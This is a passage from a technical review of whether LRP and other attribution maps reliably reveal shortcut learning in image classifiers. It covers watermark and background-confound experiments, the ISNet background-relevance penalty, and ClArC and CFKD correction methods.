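| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The confounded networks' scores fall from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicts the class, so they learned the shortcut. The balanced networks do about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both. They used LRP-ε, LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, and three other attribution methods. Their measure is the relative importance of the watermarked area,

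$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p \in W} |R_p|}{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} |R_p|},$$

where $W$ is the set of pixels that the watermark covers and $P$ is the set of all pixels. A value of 1 means that these pixels get as much absolute relevance as the average pixel. A value of 2 means twice as much, which amounts to about 24% of the total for a watermark of this size.

### Five hypotheses and the result

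Before looking at the maps, one can work out what different explanations of bright watermarks would predict. Clark and colleagues list five hypotheses.

- **Informativeness.** Relevance follows what predicts the class, so RIW should be clearly higher for the confounded networks. The watermark is always in the same place, so its absence is just as informative as its presence, and the area should score about equally high in pictures without it.
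- **Suppression.** Networks use an uninformative watermark to correct the pixels it covers. RIW should then be much higher for the balanced networks than for those that never saw a watermark, though probably a little lower than for the confounded ones.
- **Novelty.** RIW should be high only for networks that meet the watermark for the first time at test.
- **Salience.** RIW should be high whenever the watermark is in the picture, whatever the training data.
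- **None of these**, or several of them together.

These are the average RIW values for the cat images. The values for dogs are slightly lower on watermarked images, with the training sets in the same order.

| Training set | LRP-ε, watermark | LRP-ε, no watermark | LRP-αβ, watermark | LRP-αβ, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.97 | 1.17 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| Balanced | 1.76 | 1.08 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
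| No watermarks | 2.32 | 1.19 | 3.18 | 1.13 |

The watermark gets roughly twice the average relevance after every kind of training. Across all three settings, its presence in the test image explains 67% of the variance in RIW for LRP-ε and 54% for LRP-αβ. Whether the training set was confounded or balanced explains 3% of the variance for each rule. Results are similar when the watermark's position varies from image to image.

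Clark and colleagues also included two baselines that use no network. One is the raw image, with pixel values in place of relevance. The other is a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is 0 in a uniform area and 3 − 4 = −1 for a white pixel (value 1) with one black and three white neighbours. On the watermarked cat images, the raw image had an RIW of 1.40 and the filter had 1.79. The filter puts as much weight on the watermark as LRP-ε does for the balanced networks.

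Clark and colleagues conclude that relevance depends mainly on salience and little on training. At the very least, a conspicuous mark can be bright in an LRP map even when it isn't correlated with the class.

### The same pictures in inverted colours

A light watermark has both high pixel values and sharp edges. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that the lightest pixels were 0 and the darkest were 1. The pictures still showed the same scenes, and the absolute output of the Laplace filter stayed the same. The networks learned equally well, and the confounded ones again lost accuracy on balanced data, from 0.922 to 0.782.

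The two LRP variants now gave opposite results. Adding the watermark still raised the relevance of its area under LRP-αβ, but lowered it under LRP-ε in all three settings, even for the networks that used the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues infer that LRP-ε mainly follows pixel values, while LRP-αβ mainly follows edges.

This is expected for LRP-ε, which gives little relevance to pixels with values near zero. LRP-αβ also multiplies weights by pixel values in the first layer, so the encoding alone doesn't explain why it behaved differently. "Salience" is an imprecise name for what drives LRP-ε, because the watermark is equally visible to a viewer in either encoding and only the number that represents white changed. An encoding that puts white near zero can make a real shortcut look less important than the fur around it.

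### Making whole images lighter or darker

A second study in the same paper used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. Clark and colleagues stored each picture as hue, lightness and saturation, then reshaped its lightness values to follow one of three distributions, with means of 1/3 (dark), 1/2 (normal) and 2/3 (light). In the confounded set, half of the animals were dark, half of the vehicles were light, and the rest were normal. In the balanced set, a quarter of each class was dark and a quarter was light. In the baseline set, every picture was normal.

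This shortcut was stronger than the watermark. The confounded networks reached an AUROC of 0.968 on confounded images but only 0.643 on balanced ones. A faithful map should therefore give lightness more weight in dark and light images than in normal ones, because both extremes were associated with a class.

Only deconvolution showed the expected pattern, and only for the confounded networks. Under both LRP variants, the lightness channel's share of absolute relevance went up in light pictures and down in dark ones after all three kinds of training. LRP-0 would produce this difference even if the gradient never changed, because doubling the average lightness from 1/3 to 2/3 doubles its product with the gradient. However, the gap between dark and light pictures in the LRP maps was wider for the confounded networks, especially under LRP-αβ.

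Lightness affects the whole picture, so this study can't show how relevance divides between an object and its background. But it suggests that light sky or snow could gain relevance simply because its stored pixel values are high.

### How much of this is salience?

The 3% figure understates the effect of training because it covers all test images, half of which have no watermark. Whether an image has the watermark accounts for most of the variation in such a mixture, so any other factor, including training, can account for only a little.

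The means and standard errors that Clark and colleagues report allow a rough calculation for the watermarked images alone. For LRP-ε on cats, the confounded and balanced means differ by 0.21, and the scores within each setting have a standard deviation of about 0.24. With two groups of equal size, training then explains

$$R^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4} \approx 0.16, \qquad d = \frac{0.21}{0.24} .$$

The same calculation gives about 19% for LRP-αβ, which is still a modest effect. Adding the unwatermarked images back in lowers both figures to about 3%, as reported. The scores are averages over five networks, so a single map would probably separate the two settings less well.

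Training matters more when the comparison includes the networks that never saw a watermark. Under LRP-αβ, the same watermarked cats score 3.18 for those networks and 1.77 for the balanced ones, a difference of 1.41. Adding the watermark to a picture raises the balanced networks' score by only 0.78. The maps therefore depend strongly on the model. But the highest relevance comes from networks that can't have learned a correlation with the watermark, which is a problem for anyone using the maps to look for shortcuts.

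Some of that relevance may be faithful. The never-watermarked networks drop from an AUROC of 0.898 to 0.871 on balanced images and to 0.847 on confounded ones, so the watermark affects their output. Both test sets have watermarks on half their images and differ only in how the watermarks are split between the classes. The lower score when most are on dogs suggests that the watermark tends to push these networks towards "cat". Its effect varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points on the confounded images.

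The balanced networks show no such effect, scoring 0.887 and 0.886 on the same two sets. But the watermark could still change their output for individual pictures, or they could use its pixels to correct for it. Clark and colleagues report accuracy but not how much the watermark changed each logit, although they had both versions of every test picture. Measuring that change would help separate faithful relevance from method error.

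Discarding the sign of the relevance can also hide a difference between the networks. Suppose a watermark has two parts, with relevance +2 and +2 in a confounded network but +2 and −2 in a balanced one. The relevance sums to 4 in the first network and 0 in the second, but the absolute values sum to 4 in both. The results therefore don't show whether signed maps would separate the networks better.

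They also used a single architecture with three convolutional layers and kept each method at its default settings. They argue that this reflects common practice, and that tuning a method on annotated images would bias it towards what the annotators expected. That is a fair defence, but LRP composites might behave differently.

The experiment also does not closely reproduce the horse-tag case that prompted it, which involved a Fisher vector classifier instead of a neural network. Its results do not affect the evidence from the edited horse photographs, but they make a bright tag in a heatmap weaker evidence that the model learned a correlation.

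### Traffic signs in likely and unlikely places

A weaker and more natural background correlation gave different results. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, generated six sets of traffic-sign images with 82 classes and 541,200 images in all. In three sets, each sign appears where German traffic rules make it most likely. For example, wildlife warnings appear in the countryside and warnings about children appear in towns. In the other three, the surroundings are random. The three sets in each group differ in how much the camera angle varies.

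They used GradCAM and Kernel SHAP, not LRP. Kernel SHAP estimates each region's contribution from the model's outputs when different combinations of regions are blanked out. For each map, they computed the share of positive importance that falls on the sign. The table shows the averages for networks trained on frontal views.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random background | Kernel SHAP, correlated | GradCAM, random background | GradCAM, correlated |
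|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

Across all camera settings, training with the background correlation moved importance towards the background in 15 of 18 comparisons. With Kernel SHAP, the shift was never larger than 0.026.

A small shift in background relevance may be correct here, because the signs are so easy to read that the network hardly needs the background. After ConvNeXt-Small was trained on correlated frontal images, its accuracy was 99.89% with correlated backgrounds and 99.80% with random ones. The watermark shortcut, by contrast, made a difference of 13 points of AUROC. The maps in the table come from one trained network per setting. The narrow confidence intervals that Sielemann and colleagues report cover variation between images but not between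 training runs, so a difference of 0.01 could be due to chance.

The share of importance on the background also depended on the task. When the networks trained on signs of a single shape, the share on the sign rose by 0.027 to 0.080, usually more than it rose when the background correlation was absent. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network has to compare a sign with its background to recognise the outline, which is useful only if the shapes differ. This would be a legitimate use of the background, like using the gap at the top of a handwritten "4" to recognise the digit. But the single-shape networks also had 25 classes to tell apart instead of 82, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

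They conclude more broadly that background importance isn't a defect in itself. Networks trained with the background correlation did slightly but consistently better on test images that shared it, and a car on a real road will mostly encounter signs against their usual backgrounds.

### Planted backgrounds and false alarms

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) included LRP in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They pasted birds onto sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only sky or bamboo, the network chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

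They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two reference maps. The first is a mask that puts all relevance on the background. The second weights this mask by the method's own map of the background without an animal. LRP-ε had an SSIM of 0.65 with the plain mask and 0.85 with the weighted one. An LRP composite with a flat rule scored 0.69 and 0.85. They conclude that the methods can identify a spurious background.

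To support that conclusion, the comparison would also need control maps of the same pictures from a network that ignores the background. Bamboo is full of edges, so a method that highlights edges in any network would do well against the weighted mask, because the same edges would be in both maps. This is a real concern because, in a separate test in the paper, the composite's maps hardly changed when the researchers reset the upper layers of VGG-16 to random weights.

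Two years later, much the same team added the missing control. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They checked each model's dependence before looking at any map. Their spurious score is the probability

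$$P(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it}),$$

where $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. A model counts as spurious if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and class. This avoids the main ambiguity in the watermark study, because adding the signal rarely changes a normal model's prediction to $j$. It could still change the logits by less than that.

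They tested four gradient-based methods, but not LRP. The reference map puts all relevance on the planted signal. The table gives the SSIM between this reference and the maps of tagged images.

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
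| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the X-rays, the tag is more prominent in the maps of the model that relies on it. On the dog photographs, the difference almost disappears, and it reverses for the gradient method. The researchers also struggled to detect reliance on a blurred background with any of the methods, even when they knew to look for it. If salience strongly influences the maps, we would expect false alarms for a conspicuous tag and misses for a blur with few edges.

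### What people make of the maps

A person might still notice patterns that a similarity score misses. In the 2020 study, 54 participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether a company should sell the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some recommended it anyway.

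Only some of the 200 participants in the 2022 study were warned about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw predictions without explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned. The only group to reject the model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance.

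Neither study showed its participants LRP maps, but Adebayo and colleagues mention a user study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and co-workers that did. In that study, the maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output for new images.

### Objects pasted on scenes

A researcher can also keep the images fixed and change the labels. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from ten classes onto scenes from ten classes, in every combination, to get 100,000 images. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the images by object and another to classify them by scene, so the background determines the correct label for the second network but is irrelevant to the first network's task.

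With the scene replaced by grey, the object classifier's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.1%, while the scene classifier's was 9.8%, no better than chance. With the object removed, the scene classifier's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object classifier's fell to 9.7%.

In a second experiment, Yang and Kim varied how strongly a pasted dog was correlated with the type of scene. They trained ten scene classifiers. In the first classifier's training data, the dog was in every image of a bamboo forest and in no other kind of scene. For the second, it was in two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten, where it no longer helped to predict the scene. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the first classifier, but only from 95% to 93% for the last.

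GradCAM's relevance on the dog closely followed this change in accuracy. The other map-based methods, including gradient times input, responded much less. Yang and Kim did not test LRP, but LRP-0 equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. Their result is therefore evidence against using the size of a region's relevance under LRP-0 to measure the strength of a shortcut.

Their last test looks for method error directly. Starting from a picture of a dog, they adjusted a patch $\delta$ so that adding it to a scene $x$ left all of the network's logits nearly unchanged. The procedure minimises

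$$\lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert_2 - \eta \lVert \delta \rVert_2 + \mathcal{R} ,$$

where the term with $\eta$ stops the patch from vanishing and $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the pixel values valid and the changes local. In one example the logits moved by 0.2, compared with a total size of 31.9, and the patch still looked like a dog. Most methods nevertheless gave the patch much more relevance than the scene it covered, in over 80% of images. The exceptions were GradCAM and the plain gradient. Yang and Kim suspect that multiplying by the input is part of the problem.

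However, they kept only positive relevance. If some of the patch's pixels raise a logit and others lower it by the same amount, a faithful map would look wrong once its negative values are removed. Summing the signed relevance over the patch would test for this.

### The cost for a model already in use

For a given architecture and propagation rule, training matched models can determine whether a correlation in the data changes the relevance assigned to the background. This is much less practical for someone who has only one trained boat classifier and a relevance map that shows high relevance on the water.

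Training matched models would require the original training data, with enough boats on land and enough water without boats to break the correlation. Editing the photographs instead could introduce seams that the new network might learn. Each setting would also need several networks, because training is partly random. Clark and colleagues trained 75 for the fixed watermark alone, and the confounded networks' AUROC on balanced images had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The new networks would show what this kind of training usually produces, but the classifier in use might rely on the water more or less than they do.

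Some controls need no retraining. The one that takes the least compute is to run a Laplace filter over the photograph and compare its output with the LRP map. If the water gets 60% of both the filter's absolute response and the absolute relevance, the map is no brighter there than an edge detector's output would be, which gives little reason to suspect a shortcut. The match doesn't rule one out either, because networks do use edges. The same comparison works with the raw pixel values, provided they are in the encoding the network receives.

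One can also invert the colours and adjust the first layer to compensate. If the first layer pads the image with zeros, the inverted version has to pad with ones. If the water's relevance changes a lot, its original relevance depended on how the pixels were stored.

Finally, one can paste a conspicuous patch into test photographs and compare the change in the boat logit with the patch's signed relevance. If patches of several colours and textures hardly change the logit but have large net relevance, the rule probably assigns too much relevance to conspicuous regions in this network, and the relevance it assigns to bright water may also be too high.

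## Penalising background relevance during training

Retraining a classifier to reduce the relevance on the water can also test whether that relevance reflects real use of the water. If it does, the retrained classifier should depend less on the water. If the relevance is only a by-product of the propagation rule, retraining should reduce it in the map without changing the classifier's errors.

In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) penalised background relevance during training because they wanted a classifier that ignores backgrounds. They call the result ISNet, short for implicit segmentation neural network.

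### From a mask to a penalty

ISNet needs a mask for every training image, with the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. People can draw the masks, or a segmentation network can produce them. Training repeats the following steps for each batch of images.

1. Classify the images and compute the usual classification loss $L_C$.
2. Compute an LRP map for every class, with LRP-ε ($\epsilon = 0.01$) in all layers except the first, which uses the $z^B$ rule.
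3. Take absolute values and divide each map by its average absolute relevance on the object.
4. Set the relevance inside the mask to zero and pool the rest into one number, $r$. The pooling is a weighted average that favours the highest values, so a small bright tag still counts in a large dark background.
5. Turn $r$ into a penalty. With the usual settings it equals $\ln(1 + r)$, so $r = 1$ costs 0.69 and $r = 0.1$ costs about 0.1.
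6. Adjust the weights to lower the combined loss
$$L = (1 - P)\,L_C + P\,(w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2),$$
where $L_1$ is the average background penalty and $P$ sets how much the maps matter.

The last step is possible because the LRP formulas are differentiable, so one can calculate how each weight affects the map. The term $L_2$ keeps the total absolute relevance on the object within a normal range. Without it, the network could lower $r$ just by increasing the object's relevance.

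The number $r$ resembles the outside-inside ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues computed for PASCAL VOC, but $r$ also counts negative relevance. Once trained, the network uses no masks or relevance maps, so it runs as fast as an ordinary classifier.

ISNet penalises background relevance in the maps of all classes, not just the winning one, because water can also make "boat" more likely to win by lowering the "car" logit, which the map for "boat" does not show. Its training time therefore grows with the number of classes.

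### Variants with one or two maps per image

Training the original ISNet on 120 classes would take about two months. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) reduced this to about a day with three variants that need only one or two maps per image.

- **Dual ISNet** starts the propagation from all logits at once. In a joint LRP-ε map, positive relevance from one logit can cancel negative relevance from another, so the water might look unused. Dual ISNet therefore also penalises a joint map under the $z^+$ rule, which has no negative relevance to cancel.
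- **Selective ISNet** explains the quantity $\ln\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c}$, where $P_c$ is the predicted probability of the class with the lowest logit. This quantity depends on every logit. With two classes, it is simply the difference between them, so it closes the loophole with a single map.
- **Stochastic ISNet** draws one class at random for each image. The class with the highest logit has a 50% chance, and the others share the rest equally.

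### Shapes planted in the background

To test ISNet, Bassi and colleagues added a square, triangle or circle to the background of each training image, with the shape indicating the class. They then tested the networks with the shapes present, removed, or swapped so that each indicated a wrong class.

Any improvement could come from the masks, which give the network the object's location, rather than from LRP. Several baselines help separate the two effects because they use masks without LRP.

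- Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalises the gradient of the output with respect to background pixels.
- GAIN trains the network's GradCAM maps to match the mask.
- A multi-task U-Net predicts the mask as a second output alongside the class.
- A segmentation pipeline uses one network to find the object and erase everything else, and a second network to classify what remains.

Another version of ISNet penalises gradient times input instead of LRP-ε. The table shows results for photographs of three dog breeds and for three facial attributes, such as smiling. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

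| Method | Dogs, present | Dogs, removed | Dogs, reversed | Faces, present | Faces, removed | Faces, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.974 | 0.641 | 0.398 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Gradient times input | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.503 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.557 |
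| GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 | 0.886 | 0.773 | 0.633 |
| Multi-task U-Net | 0.522 | 0.455 | 0.380 | 0.985 | 0.665 | 0.351 |
| Segmentation pipeline | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Standard, trained without shapes | – | 0.556 | – | – | 0.802 | – |

The standard classifier recognised 192 of 201 dogs with the shapes present, 89 without them and 10 with the shapes reversed. Guessing would get about 67 right, so the classifier mostly relied on the shapes. ISNet's scores hardly change across the three conditions and match those of a classifier trained without the shapes. ISNet scores lower than the standard classifier when the shapes are present, as expected of a network that does not use a helpful cue.

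The multi-task U-Net also had masks but still relied on the shapes, so being able to locate the object does not by itself stop a network from using the background. The segmentation pipeline was as robust as ISNet without using relevance maps, so LRP isn't necessary for robustness.

Replacing LRP-ε with gradient times input made little difference for the dogs, where the network had 19 layers. For the faces, where the network had 121 layers, gradient times input gave stable but poor scores. Bassi and colleagues argue that LRP-ε works better in deep networks because it damps weakly active neurons, which removes noise and makes the penalty easier to minimise.

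The faster variants were just as stable. One experiment used handwritten digits with a white background pixel whose position indicated the digit. The standard classifier's accuracy was 100% with this pixel, 65.4% without it and 12.4% when its position was misleading. The original ISNet scored 98.5% in all three tests, and the faster variants scored between 96.7% and 98.3%. RRR also did well, with 97.0%, 96.7% and 96.7%, which suggests that its problems with the dogs and faces came from larger images and deeper networks.

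In a classification task with 120 dog breeds, a number in the background identified the breed. The standard classifier's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.55 when the number was removed and to 0.45 when it was misleading. Dual ISNet stayed at 0.91, Stochastic ISNet at 0.86 and Selective ISNet at 0.80. Penalising the maps of intermediate layers as well raised Selective ISNet's AUROC to 0.90. GAIN was also stable, at 0.80.

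This experiment shows most clearly that masks do more than block the planted shortcut. A standard classifier trained without the numbers, and so without the shortcut, scored only 0.81, while Dual ISNet scored 0.91 and the segmentation pipeline 0.90 despite training on images with the numbers. The masks may also have helped by showing where the dog was, or by removing the influence of the natural backgrounds.

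All these results depend on a suitable value of $P$, since a low value lets the network keep using the background. Bassi and colleagues tuned such settings for ISNet and the mask-based baselines by training on images with planted marks and validating on images without them. Planting a mark allows tuning even when the real misleading feature is unknown, but the best setting for a conspicuous number may not suit a subtler shortcut.

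### X-rays from different hospitals

The problem occurs naturally in chest X-rays. Large collections of COVID-19 images contained few healthy patients or patients with other diseases, so researchers combined collections from different hospitals. As a result, lettering, markings and other traits of the source correlate with the diagnosis. Bassi and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures, treating the lungs as the object, and tested them on images from other sources. These are the macro-averaged F1 scores.

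| Method | COVID-19, outside sources | Tuberculosis, outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| RRR | 0.550 | 0.663 |
| GAIN | 0.466 | 0.599 |
| Multi-task U-Net | 0.374 | 0.524 |
| Segmentation pipeline | 0.645 | 0.576 |

On tuberculosis images from the same sources as the training data, the standard classifier did better, scoring above 0.985 against ISNet's 0.974. ISNet was therefore about one point worse than the standard classifier on familiar sources but 17 points better on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if it had given up a shortcut. The faster variants scored between 0.715 and 0.770 on the COVID-19 task.

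This evidence is less direct than that from the planted shapes, because X-rays from another hospital also differ inside the lungs. ISNet's lead over the pipeline is not clear evidence for LRP either, because erasing the background leaves a sharp lung outline, and Bassi and colleagues suspect that the pipeline's second network used this outline as a cue. When they gave that network whole X-rays instead, its COVID-19 score fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

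### Missed dependence and false relevance

Better accuracy under changed backgrounds supports the claim that the penalised relevance carried information about the model. A cleaner map is not enough evidence for this, because the map can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

Networks with little background relevance for any class also depended little on the planted shapes, so LRP-ε can't have missed much of that dependence. However, a successful penalty doesn't show whether LRP also assigns relevance to backgrounds the model does not use.

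In the earlier network that computes $(o + b) - b$, the background receives relevance under the rule $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, even though it doesn't affect the output. Penalising that relevance would push the network towards passing $o$ straight to the output, which removes the false relevance without changing any prediction. If a network had both false relevance and a real shortcut, the penalty could remove both, and accuracy would improve just as much as if all the relevance had been genuine. ISNet's success is therefore compatible with the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which a watermark received much the same relevance whether or not it predicted the class.

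The result also depends on the propagation rule. In preliminary experiments, Bassi and colleagues penalised relevance under LRP-γ and LRP-αβ and could not make the networks resistant to background bias. They suggest that the penalty needs negative evidence and a rule with a firmer theoretical basis. They give no figures, and poor tuning could also explain the failure. But LRP-αβ produced many of the maps in the debate over background relevance, and ISNet's success with LRP-ε does not extend to those maps.

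A penalty on all background relevance does not distinguish between shortcuts and suppressors. In the earlier two-pixel example, halving the background's weight leaves half of the lighting in the output and lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%. Accuracy would fall on both familiar and unfamiliar images if the lighting varied in the same way. If a penalty lowers accuracy without improving it on new data, the penalised relevance may therefore have been faithful and useful.

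### Correcting a feature after finding it

Masks do not help when the misleading feature also covers the object, as with a colour cast over the whole image. Class artifact compensation (ClArC) methods instead correct an already trained model for one known feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes the procedure.

Someone first labels images of one class by whether they contain the feature, with $q = 1$ if they do and $q = 0$ if they don't. SpRAy's groups of similar relevance maps can supply these labels. At a chosen layer, one then estimates the direction in which the activations $a$ change with the label:

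$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a, q]}{\sigma_q^2}.$$

Using a single class prevents $v$ from also picking up the difference between the classes. The variants use this direction differently.

- **Projective ClArC** replaces each image's component along $v$ with the average $z$ of images without the feature. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the new activation is $a - v v^\top (a - z)$. For $v = (0, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0.2)$, an activation of $(3, 5)$ becomes $(3, 0.2)$.
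- **Augmentative ClArC** gives every image the feature instead, then retrains the later layers so that they stop treating it as a sign of the class.
- **Right Reason ClArC** leaves the activations alone and retrains the model with a penalty on how strongly its output changes along $v$.

If the direction also contains part of a genuine sign of the class, projection removes that part too. The penalty can be limited to particular classes, which helps when the same feature misleads the model about one class but is a valid sign of another.

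### Correction with very few counterexamples

The 2026 study compared Projective and Right Reason ClArC with three other methods. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and feature. Group DRO gives more weight to the combinations with the highest loss. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter pictures until the model changes its prediction. A teacher then checks whether each picture's true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label.

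Most of the datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the misleading feature matched the class in 98% of images, which left only 8 training and 2 validation images for each combination of class and feature that broke the pattern. In one dataset, the task was to judge the brightness of a small red square, and the misleading feature was the brightness of the background. Others used the opacity of a watermark on faces or the size of ovarian follicles under a microscope. The follicle dataset was less extreme, with at least 93 training images per combination.

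The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and feature. A model that used only the misleading feature would score about 50.

| Misleading feature and labels | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness, true labels | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
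| Background brightness, SpRAy labels | 51.1 | 52.1 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Watermark opacity, true labels | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Watermark opacity, SpRAy labels | 51.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Follicle size, true labels | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Follicle size, SpRAy labels | 72.5 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets but brought no improvement on one dataset of tissue slides, where reweighting did best. CFKD needs no labels for the misleading feature, so its scores don't vary with them, but it does need a reliable teacher. In these experiments the teacher, a network trained on balanced data, evaluated four altered versions of every training and validation image, or about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, was also the first author of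 the paper that introduced CFKD.

Reweighting was at a disadvantage on most datasets because it could use only 32 images, all from the original training set, which the model usually classified perfectly already. On the follicle dataset, where it had 372 images, it gained ten points.

ClArC's success with true labels isn't evidence about LRP, because the correction itself doesn't use relevance maps. The rows with SpRAy labels are more informative, because SpRAy gets its labels by grouping similar maps. For background brightness, these labels were nearly perfect, and correcting the model with them raised its accuracy from 51.1% to as much as 86.8%. In this case the maps did separate images by a background feature that the model used.

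SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Even for those five, automatic clustering almost never worked, and the researchers had to outline the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, knowing which feature they were looking for. For the watermark, only 6 of the 30 non-smiling faces that SpRAy put in the opaque-mark group belonged there. Maps that looked convincing did not necessarily produce good groups.

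The small validation set was a problem as well as the poor labels. With two validation images for a combination, a single image changes that combination's accuracy by 50 points and the overall average by 12.5. One of the 20 Right Reason models that scored highest in validation with SpRAy's watermark labels would have done about as well on the test images as the best model with true labels, but a worse one was chosen in validation.

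In two cases SpRAy found a pattern other than the intended one. It grouped some tissue slides by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and it grouped photographs of blond and non-blond people by background colour instead of gender. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* suggests that background colour was correlated with hair colour by chance. The researchers had no labels for background colour and did not test whether the model used it, so the groups could equally reflect how LRP responds to light and dark backgrounds.
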